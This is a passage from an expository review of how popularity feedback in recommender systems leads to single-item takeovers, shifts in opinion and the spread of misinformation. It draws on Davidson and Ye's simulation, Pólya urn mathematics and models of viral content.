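Long memory has the opposite effect. Suppose an item collects 10% of likes for 200 steps and then all of them. With δ = 5, its popularity score reaches 100% after five more steps. If the memory covers the whole run, the score is only 12% by then, and it takes another 195 steps to reach 55%. A brief surge barely changes the score, so the recommender has to give popularity more weight for the surge to lead to more showings.

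However, part of this third pattern may come from counting likes over the entire run, because long memory delays a takeover. An item that holds 10% of likes until it takes over at step 200 ends with 82% of all likes. If it takes over at step 800, it ends with 28%, although both runs finish in the same state. Once shares stop changing, the popularity score is the same for every value of δ. A longer run might therefore produce takeovers at some settings that seem to need a higher popularity weight.

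### Likes and watch time

A takeover by one item increases likes but often reduces viewing. In the simulations that vary the weight ω, likes and the average watch rate both fall as ω rises from 0 to 0.5, because some users start to get items that suit them less well. Above 0.5, likes recover while the average watch rate settles near 50%.

As users' opinions move towards a neutral winner, they become almost certain to like it, but under the watch-rate formula they still watch only half of it, however much they agree with it. With three items, the average watch rate also drops to 50% as the neutral one takes over. This is an acknowledged limitation of the formula, so the 50% figure is not a prediction about real audiences.

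Still, it shows how a recommender can lose viewing time with little drop in its score. Suppose a user always likes two items, but watches 80% of one and 50% of the other. The recommender scores their personal fit at 0.998 and 0.962. Replacing the first with the second lowers that score by less than 4% but cuts viewing by three-eighths. A platform that tracked likes would still count the second item as a success, although one that sold advertising by the minute would notice the loss.

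Real platforms face similar conflicts between measures. *Heterogeneous Multi-treatment Uplift Modeling for Trade-off Optimization in Short-Video Recommendation* (Zhai, 2025) describes work at the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou, where watch time and the number of videos viewed can move in opposite directions. The proposed system estimates how much each kind of response is worth for a particular user and uses those estimates to adjust recommendations. This is a different conflict, but here too a change can look like an improvement or a failure depending on which measure the company follows.

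Engagement also peaks away from the takeover setting in the simulation. With 21 items, likes and the watch rate both rise with α and are highest at the top of the range, so an operator who tuned α for engagement alone would move past 14, the setting associated with takeovers, towards stronger personalisation. With two items, both measures exceed 90% without a single winner. One item dominates because of the weight on popularity with everyone, combined with enough exploration for users to discover the same item, neither of which is simply a consequence of wanting more engagement.

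### Robustness of the results

Most of the patterns held when Davidson and Ye lowered the users' susceptibility to 0.2. The dip in polarisation at α = 14 became more pronounced, and the maps of ω and δ showed no notable differences. But at popularity weights above 0.6, likes in the neutral and polarised populations no longer converged. Users who started far from the viral item stayed far from it, so they didn't learn to like it. In a polarised population, a viral item's high approval therefore depends on users changing their minds.

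This check changes one assumption about users and leaves the recommender unchanged. Repeating each run 50 times separately addresses chance variation within a fixed model. Ekstrand, Carterette and Diaz (2023), in *Distributionally-Informed Recommender System Evaluation*, distinguish such randomness from uncertainty about whether the experimental choices were appropriate. More runs reduce the effect of randomness on an estimated average, but they don't reduce uncertainty about those choices.

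In *Simulation as Experiment*, Winecoff, Sun and colleagues (2021) reproduced two published simulations and found that seemingly minor implementation details often made surprisingly large differences. In one case, they compared each user with the person whose true preferences were most similar, while the original study had used preferences as estimated by the algorithm. Changing this one line of code among hundreds reversed the conclusion about whether two common kinds of recommender make users' behaviour more alike than an ideal recommender would.

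The Davidson and Ye model contains a choice of this kind. Its average watch rate for an item is undefined until the user has seen the item, because the formula divides by the number of showings. The calculations above treat the missing value as 0. If the code treated it as 25%, the model's neutral point for viewing time, untried items would start with a higher score. A user with one favourite would then get something untried about once in 35 steps at α = 18, nearly the same rate as at α = 14 under the original assumption. The range of α in which takeovers occur could therefore shift by several points without any change in how users behave. The value 14 has no meaning outside this scoring rule, and an engineer could not compare it with a setting on a real platform.

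Davidson and Ye also did not fit any of the four settings to data, and they acknowledge in their conference summary that comparing the takeover model with real-world data remains future work. Barlacchi and colleagues instead started their simulation from the recorded purchases of 1,021 Amazon shoppers and the listening histories of 366 Last.fm users. The initial preferences and popularity of items are therefore based on real data, although later choices still follow rules that the researchers wrote.

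## Mathematical theory: when popularity feedback ends in monopoly

The feedback loop in Davidson and Ye's simulation resembles a much simpler process, the Pólya urn, which mathematicians have studied since Eggenberger and Pólya described it in 1923. The urn starts with one red and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this forever. If colours stand for items and balls for likes, the urn models a recommender that shows each item in proportion to its total likes, to users who like everything they see.

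In the Pólya urn, the share of red balls always settles at some value, but that value is random. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final share between 0 and 100% is equally likely. With more items, early luck still permanently affects the shares, but no item gets a monopoly. If 21 items start with one like each, the top item's long-run share averages about 17%.

### The feedback exponent

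A small change to the rule gives very different results. Suppose item i has $x_i$ likes, and the chance that it gets the next one is

$$P(i) = \frac{x_i^r}{\sum_j x_j^r}$$

The feedback exponent r controls how strongly past popularity counts. The Pólya urn has r = 1. Sidorova (2018), in *Time-Dependent Balls and Bins Model with Positive Feedback*, summarises what mathematicians have proved for equally good items:

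- If r is below 1, the shares even out, whatever the starting position.
- If r = 1, each item keeps a random share.
- If r is above 1, one item gets every like from some point on.

The table shows what happens to the leader under three exponents when two items start with 52 and 48 likes. The values in the middle columns are calculated without chance, as if every new like split exactly according to the odds.

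| r | Chance of getting the next like | Share at 1,000 likes | Share at 10,000 likes | Long-run result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 51.0% | 50.6% | 50.2% | Equal shares |
| 1 | 52.0% | 52% | 52% | A random lasting share, usually between 42% and 62% |
| 2 | 54.0% | 68% | 94% | All further likes go to one item |

The odds for the next like differ by only three percentage points between the top and bottom rows, so the three rules would be hard to tell apart over the next hundred likes. Their long-run results differ because the effect compounds. At r = 2 the leading item gets a larger share of new likes than it already holds, which increases its lead, while at r = 0.5 it gets a smaller share.

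### Why the threshold is at r = 1

Oliveira (2018), in *The Onset of Dominance in Balls-in-Bins Processes with Feedback*, gives a short proof that works for any feedback rule F, where F(j) is the weight of an item with j likes. The proof gives each item its own alarm clock, and each ring adds a like to that item. While the item has j likes, the wait for the next ring is random, with an average of 1/F(j). If the waits are exponentially distributed, so that the time already spent waiting doesn't affect how much longer the wait is likely to be, then the chance that item i rings next is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights, as in the urn. With the clocks, however, each item gains likes independently of the others.

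The average time an item needs to collect infinitely many likes is the sum of all its average waits. Monopoly occurs if

$$\sum_{j=1}^{\infty} \frac{1}{F(j)} < \infty$$

With F(j) = j², the sum is about 1.64, so each item collects infinitely many likes in a finite time. One item finishes first, when the others have only finitely many likes. In the urn, this means that the winner receives every like after some point. With F(j) = j, the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so no item ever finishes and they all keep collecting likes.

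*Asymptotics of generalized Pólya urns with non-linear feedback* (Gottfried and Grosskinsky, 2023) distinguishes strong monopoly, in which the losers stop getting likes, from weak monopoly, in which the winner's share approaches 100% but the losers still get occasional likes. Weak monopoly arises in a narrow zone between the two cases, where F grows faster than j but too slowly for the sum to be finite, as j log j does. One of the losers then gets nearly all of the likes that don't go to the winner.

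A permanent leader requires much less feedback than a monopoly. Iyer (2024), in *Fixation of leadership in non-Markovian growth processes*, shows that one item eventually stays in the lead forever if and only if the sum of 1/F(j)² is finite, which requires r > 1/2. At r = 0.7, one item ends up permanently ahead in number of likes even though all shares converge to the same value. At r = 1/2, the leader keeps changing. A chart that has had the same number one for years is therefore weak evidence of winner-take-all feedback.

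These results assume that likes arrive one at a time, whereas the simulated recommender serves 500 users at once. Sidorova proved that for two items this makes little difference if users choose independently. With batches of constant size, r above 1 still gives monopoly and r = 1 still leaves both items with a lasting share. The result changes if every user in a batch gets the same item, because chance errors then push all users in the same direction instead of cancelling out. According to earlier work that Sidorova cites, one item can then end up with everything even at r = 1, provided that the batches grow in proportion to the total.

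The urn also has unlimited popularity memory. Suppose instead that only the previous step counts, that 500 users like whatever they see, and that the recommender follows the proportional rule. The shares of two equal items then drift at random until one item has all the likes, which takes about 700 steps on average. Ravazzi and colleagues found this kind of takeover in their one-step model, and it doesn't require an exponent above 1. Long memory prevents it because each new like is a smaller fraction of the accumulated total.

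### How early a small lead decides the winner

Above r = 1 there will be a monopolist, but the sum says nothing about which item it will be or how soon it will become apparent. Gottfried and Grosskinsky quote a formula for two equal items that applies when both already have many likes. If the items have N + d and N − d likes, the leader's chance of winning is approximately

$$\Phi\left(d\,\sqrt{\frac{4r-2}{N}}\right)$$

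where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. At r = 2 the 52:48 leader has about a 76% chance. With the same percentages but ten times as many likes, 520 to 480, the chance is 98.6%. At 5,200 to 4,800 the leader is practically certain to win.

So a lead of four percentage points is a mild advantage after 100 likes but a decisive one after 10,000. Oliveira proved the stronger result that, once the total number of likes is large, an item with 52% of them will very probably never fall back even to 51%. Shares therefore look most changeable while the outcome is still undecided, and an upset becomes unlikely long before the leader looks dominant.

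A clear lead can take a long time to emerge, however. The chance that the eventual loser still holds a sizeable fraction of all likes, say 40%, falls only as $n^{1-r}$, where n is the total number of likes. Making such a close contest ten times rarer takes ten times as many likes at r = 2, but ten billion times as many at r = 1.1. A platform with an exponent slightly above 1 would therefore move towards monopoly in theory, but too slowly for anyone to observe.

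### Quality and position

Real items differ in quality, and a page has better and worse positions. Economists combine the two in trial-offer markets, in which a customer first tries a product and then decides whether to buy it. In the version of Van Hentenryck, Abeliuk and colleagues (2018), in *On the Optimality and Predictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence*, product i has an initial appeal $A_i$, a quality $q_i$, which is the chance that a customer who tries it will buy it, and a visibility $v_i$, which depends on its position in the list. After $d_i$ purchases, the chance that the next purchase is product i is

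$$\frac{v_i\,q_i\,(A_i + d_i)}{\sum_j v_j\,q_j\,(A_j + d_j)}$$

This model is an urn with r = 1, but products with a higher vq turn more of the attention they get into purchases. Van Hentenryck and colleagues proved that if the platform always lists products from best to worst, the best one ends up with the entire market. Appeal affects only the starting position, so it doesn't matter in the long run. If the products are equally good and equally visible, their market shares again settle at random values.

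The proof depends on vq, so a fixed list in the wrong order also produces a predictable monopoly, but possibly for the wrong product. Suppose the top position has a visibility of 0.7 and the next one 0.2. A product of quality 0.5 at the top has a vq of 0.35, while a product of quality 0.8 below it has a vq of 0.16. The worse product takes over every time, regardless of early luck, because the platform listed it first.

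The exponent r applied to past popularity determines how much quality differences are magnified. For two equally visible products with qualities q of 0.6 and 0.5, shares of purchases settle in proportion to $q^{1/(1-r)}$ when r is below 1. The better product gets 55% of purchases at r = 0, 59% at r = 0.5, 86% at r = 0.9 and all of them at r = 1.

Above r = 1, the better product is no longer guaranteed to win, because early chance can outweigh quality. Gottfried and Grosskinsky show that either product can become the monopolist, although once there have been many purchases, the current market shares almost determine which one does. At r = 2, the worse product in this example will probably win if it holds more than about 55% of the market. Quality still matters, since the better product can win from as little as 46%.

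Hence r = 1 is a special case in which the best product eventually takes the whole market, at least when visibility is equal, but this happens very slowly. If the two products start with 100 purchases each and chance plays no part, the better one needs about 53 million purchases to reach a 90% share. Davidson and Ye's whole simulation contains 500,000 recommendations. Van Hentenryck and colleagues report that their simulations of a 50-song market favoured the best song fairly quickly, but those markets also gave it the most visible position, which widens the gap in vq.

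A platform that maximises purchases at every step may not get the most purchases overall. Abeliuk, Berbeglia and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Optimizing Cultural Markets*, proposed a performance ranking, which orders the list to maximise expected purchases from the next customer. Van Hentenryck and colleagues give a three-product example in which this reduces total expected purchases. The best product has little initial appeal, so the performance ranking puts a lower-quality but more appealing product on top, which yields 0.463 expected purchases from the first customer. Ranking by quality yields slightly fewer, 0.458, but a purchase of the best product makes it much more attractive to the next customer. Over two customers, the quality ranking yields 0.975 expected purchases and the performance ranking 0.946.

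### What exploration changes

The platform in that example knows every product's quality. A recommender usually has to learn it, which requires showing items that are not currently ahead. Suppose a fraction ε of recommendations is completely random and the rest follow the urn. For k equally good items, the chance that item i gets the next like becomes

$$P(i) = (1-\varepsilon)\,\frac{x_i^r}{\sum_j x_j^r} + \frac{\varepsilon}{k}$$

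At r = 1, any amount of exploration removes the lasting effect of early luck. The popularity part preserves existing shares and the random part pulls them towards 1/k, so all shares eventually become equal. Convergence can be slow, because the gap between shares shrinks as $n^{-\varepsilon}$. With ε = 0.1, halving the gap takes about a thousand times as many likes, so a 52:48 split after 100 likes would on average still be 51:49 after 100,000.

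At r = 2, exploration has to be much more frequent. The popularity part now enlarges a small gap between two items, and the random part outweighs it only if ε is above one half. Below that, one item still locks in, and its long-run share is

$$\frac{1+\sqrt{1-2\varepsilon}}{2}$$

This gives the leader about 95% at ε = 0.1, 82% at ε = 0.3 and 66% at ε = 0.45. Random recommendations guarantee the loser a minimum share, but they don't make the contest fair, because which item leads still depends on early chance. So a platform could truthfully report that every item gets regular exposure while the same items stayed at the top of its charts.

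The limit of one half holds only for two items. With ten items at r = 2 and ε = 0.55, equal shares are stable, so a small lead dies out. But an item that gets above about 13% of all likes tends to rise to 43% and stay there. The outcome therefore depends on where the system starts, as it also does in the softmax recommender.

The timing of exploration matters as well as its amount. Suppose r = 2 and a recommender gives one of two equally liked items four extra likes. If both had 50 likes, the favoured item's chance of eventual monopoly rises from 50% to about 75%. With 500 likes each, it rises to 59%, and with 5,000 each, to 53%. In the first few hundred showings, a recommender can settle the outcome with a mistake that would be easy to correct if made later.

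Bandit theory studies how to choose repeatedly between options with unknown rewards, and one branch of it addresses this. In the standard problem, trying a bad option reduces the reward for that round only and doesn't change the other options. *Bandit Learning with Positive Externalities* (2018) drops that assumption. In its model, satisfied users attract more users with the same tastes, through an arrival process modelled on urns. If a platform favours the wrong option early on, it attracts an audience that prefers that option. The data will seem to confirm the choice, and users who would have shown that another option was better become rare. One strategy the paper analyses is to explore at random for an initial period, then commit to the option that appears best.

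In *Incentivized Bandit Learning with Self-Reinforcing User Preferences* (2021), users choose for themselves, and the platform can influence them only by paying them to try an option. The analysis divides time into three phases. The platform first explores the options, then pays users to choose the one that looks best, and finally stops paying as popularity sustains that option. The same popularity feedback also makes early mistakes more harmful.

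Exploration can also change what users like. Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025), in *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, analysed a bandit recommender that treats tastes as fixed while its recommendations shift them. They found that the balance between exploration and exploitation strongly affects users' long-run preferences, and that more exploitation can polarise them. Their recommender doesn't reward general popularity, so strict exploitation reinforces each user's existing leanings rather than drawing everyone to one item. The simulated recommender seems to behave similarly at α = 18.

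### A threshold for the softmax recommender

Davidson and Ye's recommender turns popularity into exposure through softmax, which has no fixed exponent. The strength of the feedback depends heavily on what goes into the softmax. Davidson and Ye use each item's share of recent likes, which can never exceed 1, so the feedback is much milder than it would be with raw like counts. Raw counts would make the feedback exponential, which is far stronger than any power. Gottfried and Grosskinsky work out a case with three items that have 6, 4 and 4 likes, in which the leader has a 65% to 71% chance of getting every later like.

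Economists call the softmax rule a multinomial logit model. Ceyhan, Mousavi and Saberi (2011), in *Social Influence and Evolution of Market Share*, showed that in such a model inequality increases with the strength of social influence, and that strong enough influence leads to monopoly. Davidson and Ye did not calculate how strong the influence must be for monopoly to occur in their simulated recommender. The following estimate, made for comparison with their results, is simplified and leaves out a large part of their model.

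Suppose that all users like all k items equally, so that personal fit is the same for every item and cancels out. Only popularity is left. If item i has a share $C_i$ of recent likes, its chance of recommendation is proportional to $e^{sC_i}$, where s = αω is the softmax parameter times the popularity weight. Now look for a state that reproduces itself, in which one item has a share C and the others split the rest evenly. The ratio between the leader's share and a rival's must equal the ratio between their chances of recommendation:

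$$\frac{(k-1)\,C}{1-C} = \exp\left(s\left[C - \frac{1-C}{k-1}\right]\right)$$

Solving for s gives

$$s = \frac{\ln\left[(k-1)\,C/(1-C)\right]}{C - (1-C)/(k-1)}$$

For each number of items, this expression has a minimum. If s is lower than that, no one-winner state can sustain itself.

The even state, in which each item has a share of 1/k, is always an equilibrium, but it may be unstable. If an item's share rises slightly above 1/k, its chance of recommendation rises by s/k times that increase. The deviation therefore dies out if s is below k and grows if s is above k.

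| Items (k) | Lowest s with a one-winner state | Leader's share at that point | Even state becomes unstable at |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 3.2 | 63% | s = 4 |
| 11 | 4.7 | 74% | s = 11 |
| 21 | 5.5 | 78% | s = 21 |

Between the two values of s, both states can persist under the same settings, partly because popularity feedback barely helps items that are slightly ahead but strongly helps items that are far ahead. For a small change in share, softmax behaves like a power rule with an exponent of sC, so the effective exponent increases with the item's own popularity. With 21 items and s = 7, the exponent is 0.33 for an item with an even share, well inside the range where leads fade, and 3.5 for an item with half of all recent likes.

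There must then be a barrier, a share above which an item rises and below which it falls back. The equation gives that too. These are the values for 21 items with ω = 0.5:

| α | Share needed to take off | Share after takeover |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | No one-winner state | None |
| 12 | 56% | 93% |
| 14 | 40% | 98% |
| 18 | 25% | 99.7% |

At α = 14, for example, an item with 50% of recent likes gets 58% of the next recommendations and keeps growing, while an item with 30% gets only 24% and shrinks.

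Physicists know this equation from the mean-field Potts model, in which each of many particles takes one of several states and tends to take the most common one. *Glauber Dynamics for the mean-field Potts Model* (Cuff, Ding and colleagues, 2012) analyses a version in which particles update one at a time. Its formulas match the softmax case if s is twice its parameter β. It proves that as soon as one-winner states exist, the system can get stuck, and the time until its starting point stops mattering grows exponentially with the number of particles. *Sharp mixing time asymptotics of Glauber dynamics for the Curie-Weiss-Potts model* (Kim and Lee, 2026) precisely estimates how long the system takes to move between one-winner states in the range where they dominate. In a large population, chance alone would change the winner extremely rarely.

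The times don't apply exactly to the simulation, where 500 users update together and popularity is measured over five steps. Still, coexistence fits the example run well. A mixed state that resists small disturbances can last for hundreds of steps, and if one item crosses the barrier, it takes over abruptly and lastingly. Runs with identical settings can differ in when this happens, or whether it happens within 1,000 steps.

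But the calculation doesn't explain how an item crosses the barrier. Five steps contain at most 2,500 likes, so an even split gives each of 21 items about 119, with random variation of about 11. An item would need 1,000 likes to reach 40%. Chance alone can't produce that lead, so something else must build up the item's share first. Most likely, users slowly discover a mild item that suits most of them. The barrier is also lower if fewer items are in contention. With 11 contenders at α = 14, it drops to about 24%.

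### How well the calculation fits the simulation

With 21 items and ω = 0.5, the lowest workable s is 5.5, which corresponds to α = 11. Davidson and Ye saw signs of takeovers at α = 14. These figures are compatible, since a one-winner state that exists at α = 12 but requires 56% of recent likes may never arise within 1,000 steps.

With 11 items and α = 7, the calculated onset is ω = 0.67, but the simulated outcome changes near 0.5. Most of that gap comes from treating all 11 items as contenders. Counting only the five that a neutral user likes lowers the onset to the 0.51 calculated earlier. With 21 items, however, the same correction moves the predicted onset from α = 11 to about 9, further from where takeovers appeared.

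The even state should never become unstable with 11 items at α = 7, because s cannot exceed 7 even when ω is 1. According to the calculation, every takeover in that part of the simulation therefore requires some influence besides popularity. One such influence is the spread of starting opinions, which favours the neutral item.

Other results contradict the calculation, and all of them involve differences between users or between items. The calculation predicts that takeovers become easier as α rises, with the barrier falling to 25% at α = 18, but no item wins in the simulated example at that setting. The calculation leaves out personal history, which keeps users with their early favourites at high α.

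With two items, α = 7 and ω = 0.5, s is 3.5, well above the value of 2 at which an even split becomes unstable. One item should therefore win every time, but in the simulation the division into two camps prevents this.

The calculation also misses takeovers that do occur. At s = 3.5 it predicts that a single winner is possible with three or four items but not with five or more, while the simulation has takeovers at odd numbers of items from 5 to 9. This is again partly because users like only some of the items. With five or seven items, a neutral user reliably likes just three, and an s of 2.7 is enough for a single winner among three contenders. Odd numbers also favour a takeover because they place one item exactly at 0, where it has no equal, whereas even numbers leave two equally good items competing for the same users.

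## Models of belief: which content wins and what it does to opinions

In Davidson and Ye's simulation, the item that takes over is neutral or nearly so, and the takeover draws users' opinions together. In the model in *Learning from Viral Content* (Dasaratha and He, 2022; last revised March 2026), a feed that favours popular stories can fill up with false ones, and rational users keep those stories popular. Much of the disagreement comes from what each paper measures. Davidson and Ye measure how far apart and how extreme opinions are, and by that measure a single winner looks good for a divided population. Dasaratha and He measure whether the popular stories are true.

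### What a takeover does to opinions

Davidson and Ye use two measures. Dispersion, their measure of polarisation, is twice the average distance between a user's opinion and the population's mean opinion:

$$M_D = \frac{2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|x_i-\bar{x}|$$

Radicalisation is the average squared opinion:

$$M_R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}x_i^2$$

Dispersion and radicalisation reach their maximums, 2 and 1 respectively, when users split into two equal camps at −1 and 1. If every user held the opinion 1, radicalisation would still be 1, but dispersion would be 0.

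With 21 items, dispersion and radicalisation increase most when no item dominates. Above α = 16, where users get strongly personalised recommendations, dispersion in the neutral population rises by 34.35% and radicalisation by 68.89%. Radicalisation starts at 0.14, so this increase takes it to about 0.24, slightly below the polarised population's starting level of 0.27. In the polarised population, both measures fall at every value of α.

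The watch-rate formula helps explain the increase. A user with an opinion of 0.3 will almost certainly like both the item at 0.1 and the item at 0.7, but watches 54% of the first and 74% of the second. The longer a user watches an item, the more it influences their opinion. If the recommender settles on the item at 0.7, the user's opinion ends up near 0.66, compared with about 0.135 if it settles on the item at 0.1.

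This result depends on users being very impressionable. When Davidson and Ye lowered susceptibility from 0.9 to 0.2, both measures fell at every α, even in the neutral population, and personalisation no longer radicalised users on average.

Takeovers have the opposite effect to strong personalisation. Both measures fall substantially when there are three to nine items, and also when the popularity weight is above 0.5. At α = 14 the reported averages mix runs with and without a takeover, so the opinion formula gives a cleaner estimate. The table shows where opinions would settle if a neutral population with a susceptibility of 0.9 saw only the winning item.

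| Winner's stance | Final opinions | Change in dispersion | Change in radicalisation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −0.18 to 0.18 | −82% | −97% |
| 0.1 | −0.10 to 0.26 | −82% | −92% |
| 0.5 | 0.29 to 0.56 | −87% | +34% |
| 1 | 0.80 to 1 | −90% | +467% |

Dispersion falls by more than 80% in every row, because any item that fills all the feeds pulls opinions towards one point. Radicalisation depends on where that point is, falling if the winning item's stance is 0.4 and rising if its stance is 0.5. So in this model takeovers reduce polarisation almost automatically, but they reduce radicalisation only if a mild item wins.

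Davidson and Ye write in their conference summary that no extreme item went viral in their simulations, but that they would expect one to radicalise the population. The bottom row supports this expectation only for impressionable users. At a susceptibility of 0.2, an extreme winner would raise radicalisation by about a fifth, and a neutral one would lower it by about the same amount.

### Why the middle wins

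The item in the middle wins because most users start within liking distance of it. In the neutral population, about 79% of users start within that distance of the item at 0, compared with 50% for the item at 0.5 and 10% for the item at 1. Davidson and Ye see a parallel in the inoffensive memes and jokes that often go viral on real platforms. The parallel is loose, since a joke probably spreads because it is funny, not because its stance suits most people.

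The extreme item loses because it gets too few likes early on, though it could easily keep an audience once it had one. A user with an opinion of 0.1 who sees the item at 1 will probably not like it but will watch 62% of it, and that one showing moves the user's opinion to 0.60. The user will then almost certainly like the item next time. According to the same equations, even a user who started at −1 would eventually come to like it. A platform could therefore create the audience the item needs by promoting it for a while regardless of likes.

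The advantage of the middle also depends on the assumptions that users at the extremes are no more active than anyone else and that everyone's likes go into the same popularity total. D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, changed both assumptions. They showed 1,534 people in the US ranked lists of ten news items about the same event, two for each of five political stances from extreme left to extreme right. Participants clicked on one item and said whether they would like or share it. Their choices then changed the ranking for the next participants.

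When everyone shared one ranking based only on clicks, centrist items ranked highest, even though participants' own views clustered towards the extremes. Centrist items had an average rank of 2.4, close to the best possible average of 1.5, while extreme-left items averaged 6.0 and extreme-right items 7.7. The result is good support for Davidson and Ye's inference under roughly the conditions they assumed.

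The other version kept separate rankings for left, centre and right, and gave an item one point for a click alone and 101 points for a click followed by a like or share. For right-leaning participants, extreme-right items rose to an average rank of 3.2 and centrist ones dropped to 5.5. Left-leaning participants saw a milder shift, with moderate-left items ranked highest. On both sides, clicks on extreme items from a participant's own side increased by about 20%, mostly at the expense of centrist news.

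One reason is that people with extreme views react more. In a preliminary experiment by D'Ignazi and colleagues, about half of them liked or shared what they had clicked on, compared with 30–40% of moderates and centrists. That difference alone probably wouldn't overturn the result in Davidson and Ye's model, where the neutral item starts with nearly eight times as many users in reach as the most extreme one. Separating the audiences probably matters more. The experiment changed both features at once, but personalisation had the stronger effect in simulations that varied them one at a time.

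*Ranking for engagement*, by Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, describes a related theoretical trade-off in which giving likes and shares more weight in a ranking raises engagement but also spreads more misinformation. D'Ignazi and colleagues measured what people chose to read, so their experiment does not show whether anyone's opinions changed.

### When there is no middle

*The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations*, which Davidson and Ye extended, models a single user and only two articles, with positions −1 and 1. The user's next opinion is a weighted average of their starting opinion, their current opinion and the article's position. The user clicks with probability ½ + ½xp, where x is the user's opinion and p is the article's position, so a neutral user clicks half the time. The recommender usually shows whichever article has had more clicks per showing.

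In one of the paper's examples, the user starts at 0.3, the three weights are 0.15, 0.70 and 0.15, and the recommender shows the more successful position 95% of the time. The user's opinion settles around 0.60 if the positive article gets ahead and around −0.30 if the negative one does. A random recommender would show an even mixture, which leads to 0.15. At these settings, any user who starts between −0.9 and 0.9 can end up with mostly positive or mostly negative articles. Lock-in can therefore happen separately for each user, without any popularity score.

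The recommender gets more clicks when it pushes opinions outwards. In this example, users click on 77% of recommendations when opinions settle at 0.60 and 63.5% when they settle at −0.30, but only 50% when articles are random. If the recommender showed the less successful position 20% of the time instead of 5%, the positive outcome would fall from 0.60 to 0.45, and clicks would drop from 77% to 63.5%.

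*Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (2026) uses this single-user model as a baseline and considers recommenders designed to optimise a stated objective over time. In some mathematical regimes, the optimum no longer guarantees stable opinions, or the recommender cannot reach an optimum at all, so better planning by the recommender does not always solve the problem.

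Davidson and Ye's two-item runs agree with the single-user model. Both populations end up highly polarised and radicalised, and adding a third item at 0 reverses the effect. They compare the two-item case to American two-party politics and the three-item case to systems with more parties. That comparison goes far beyond the evidence, but a recommender cannot draw people to a moderate position that nobody has supplied. Adding many more positions does not keep improving matters, because users then find content near their starting opinions and change little.

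*Modelling Opinion Dynamics in the Age of Algorithmic Personalisation* (Perra and Rocha, 2018) also allows only two opinions, A and B, but connects 100,000 users in a social network. Each user occasionally posts their opinion and then reads a timeline of 20 posts. If 30% of those posts favour A, the user adopts A with 30% probability.

Sorting the timeline has little effect on the overall balance if opinions A and B start at 50–50. This is true even when the platform puts posts that agree with the user first, although like-minded clusters form in networks where friends tend to know each other. If A starts with 20%, it survives, but the same sorting cuts its share to between 6% and 9% because many supporters of B stop seeing A altogether.

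A central push has a much larger effect. Perra and Rocha replaced a random 10% of each timeline, about two posts in 20, with posts for A. Starting from 20%, A overtook B within about 100 to 150 steps, and almost everyone held it by step 500. This small push is enough because users would otherwise reproduce the existing balance on average. Replacing one in ten of the posts that would have favoured B makes B's expected share shrink by a tenth each time users update. That share would fall from 80% to 47% after five updates and keep falling.

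The push works equally well for either opinion. Here the platform has chosen the winner, and the population's agreement contains no information about what people preferred beforehand. Perra and Rocha's users also have no lasting attachment to their first opinion, which makes complete conversion easier than in Davidson and Ye's model.

### When the popular side is wrong

Dasaratha and He study a question with a correct answer, such as whether a new treatment works. Their popularity weight, λ, is unrelated to the susceptibility in Davidson and Ye's model, which has the same symbol. The model runs as follows:

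1. A user arrives and finds one news story about the question. The story is true with probability q, which is above one half. The user posts it, and it starts with a popularity score of 1.
2. The platform shows the user K earlier stories. It fills each place in the feed by popularity with probability λ, so that a story shared twice as often is twice as likely to appear. Otherwise it picks a story at random.
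3. The user works out which answer is more likely, taking into account how the feed selects stories, and shares C of the K stories. Users want to share true stories.
4. Each share adds 1 to a story's score, and the next user arrives.

Users do not see the scores or know how many people came before them. The quantity to follow is x, the fraction of all popularity points that belong to true stories. The chance that any given place in the feed holds a true story is

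$$p = \lambda x + (1-\lambda)q$$

Suppose that users share stories from whichever side has the majority in their feed, and that K is odd, so there are no ties. Each user adds C + 1 points, one for the new story and C for the shares. If M(p) is the chance that most of the K stories are true, the expected fraction of new points that goes to true stories is

$$\phi(x) = \frac{q + C\,M(p)}{1+C}$$

The share of true stories rises when φ(x) is above x and falls when φ(x) is below x. It settles where φ(x) = x, provided that small deviations on at least one side die out. Dasaratha and He call such a point a steady state, which is misleading if most stories in the feed are false.

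One of their examples has seven stories in the feed, three shares per user and stories that are true 55% of the time. Solving the equation for this case gives the following steady states.

| Popularity weight λ | Share of popularity held by true stories |
| --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 63% |
| 0.6 | 78% |
| 0.76 | 85% or 31% |
| 1 | 88% or 15% |

Dasaratha and He prove that accuracy rises with λ, the weight on popularity, until λ reaches a critical value, λ*, which is about 0.76 in this example. Up to that point, popularity helps because a random story reflects only one user's discovery, while a popular story also reflects the judgement of the people who shared it, each of whom had seen several other stories.

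A misleading steady state appears abruptly at λ*. Just below λ*, true stories always end up with about 85% of all popularity. At λ = 0.76, they may instead end up with 31%, even though 55% of the stories that users post are still true. In that case, about 63% of the stories in the feed are false. This misleading outcome has a positive probability as soon as it exists, so expected accuracy drops suddenly at λ*. A platform that had seen only improvements from raising λ would get no warning of the drop from average accuracy.

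Chance events early on determine which outcome occurs. If λ is 1 and users follow the majority, true stories tend to gain popularity when they hold more than about 48% of it and lose popularity when they hold less. A run of false stories among the first few users can push true stories below that level.

### Why rational users do not prevent it

Users in this model know how the feed works and that it may be misleading, but they cannot tell which of the two states the platform is in. If they were certain that misleading states could not occur, they would follow the majority of the feed, because it would be better evidence than a single story of their own. Above λ*, following the majority makes a misleading state possible. Dasaratha and He use this argument to prove that every equilibrium above λ* has a possible misleading state. An equilibrium here is a way of sharing that no user would want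 to change, given what everyone else does.

Users do become more cautious, but this does not make misleading outcomes rare. Dasaratha and He estimated equilibria for λ = 1, with the same story quality and number of shares. With ten stories in the feed, users follow it only if at least seven agree, and otherwise share stories that match their own discovery. In 10,000 simulated histories of 40,000 periods each, false stories were ahead at the end in 28.1%. The figure was 28.2% with eight stories in the feed and 35.7% with six.

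This differs from the older economic theory of herding, in which people copy earlier choices and their own information eventually stops affecting what anyone does. In Dasaratha and He's model, new and mostly correct evidence keeps arriving and still determines what some users share, but it cannot outweigh the stories that are already popular.

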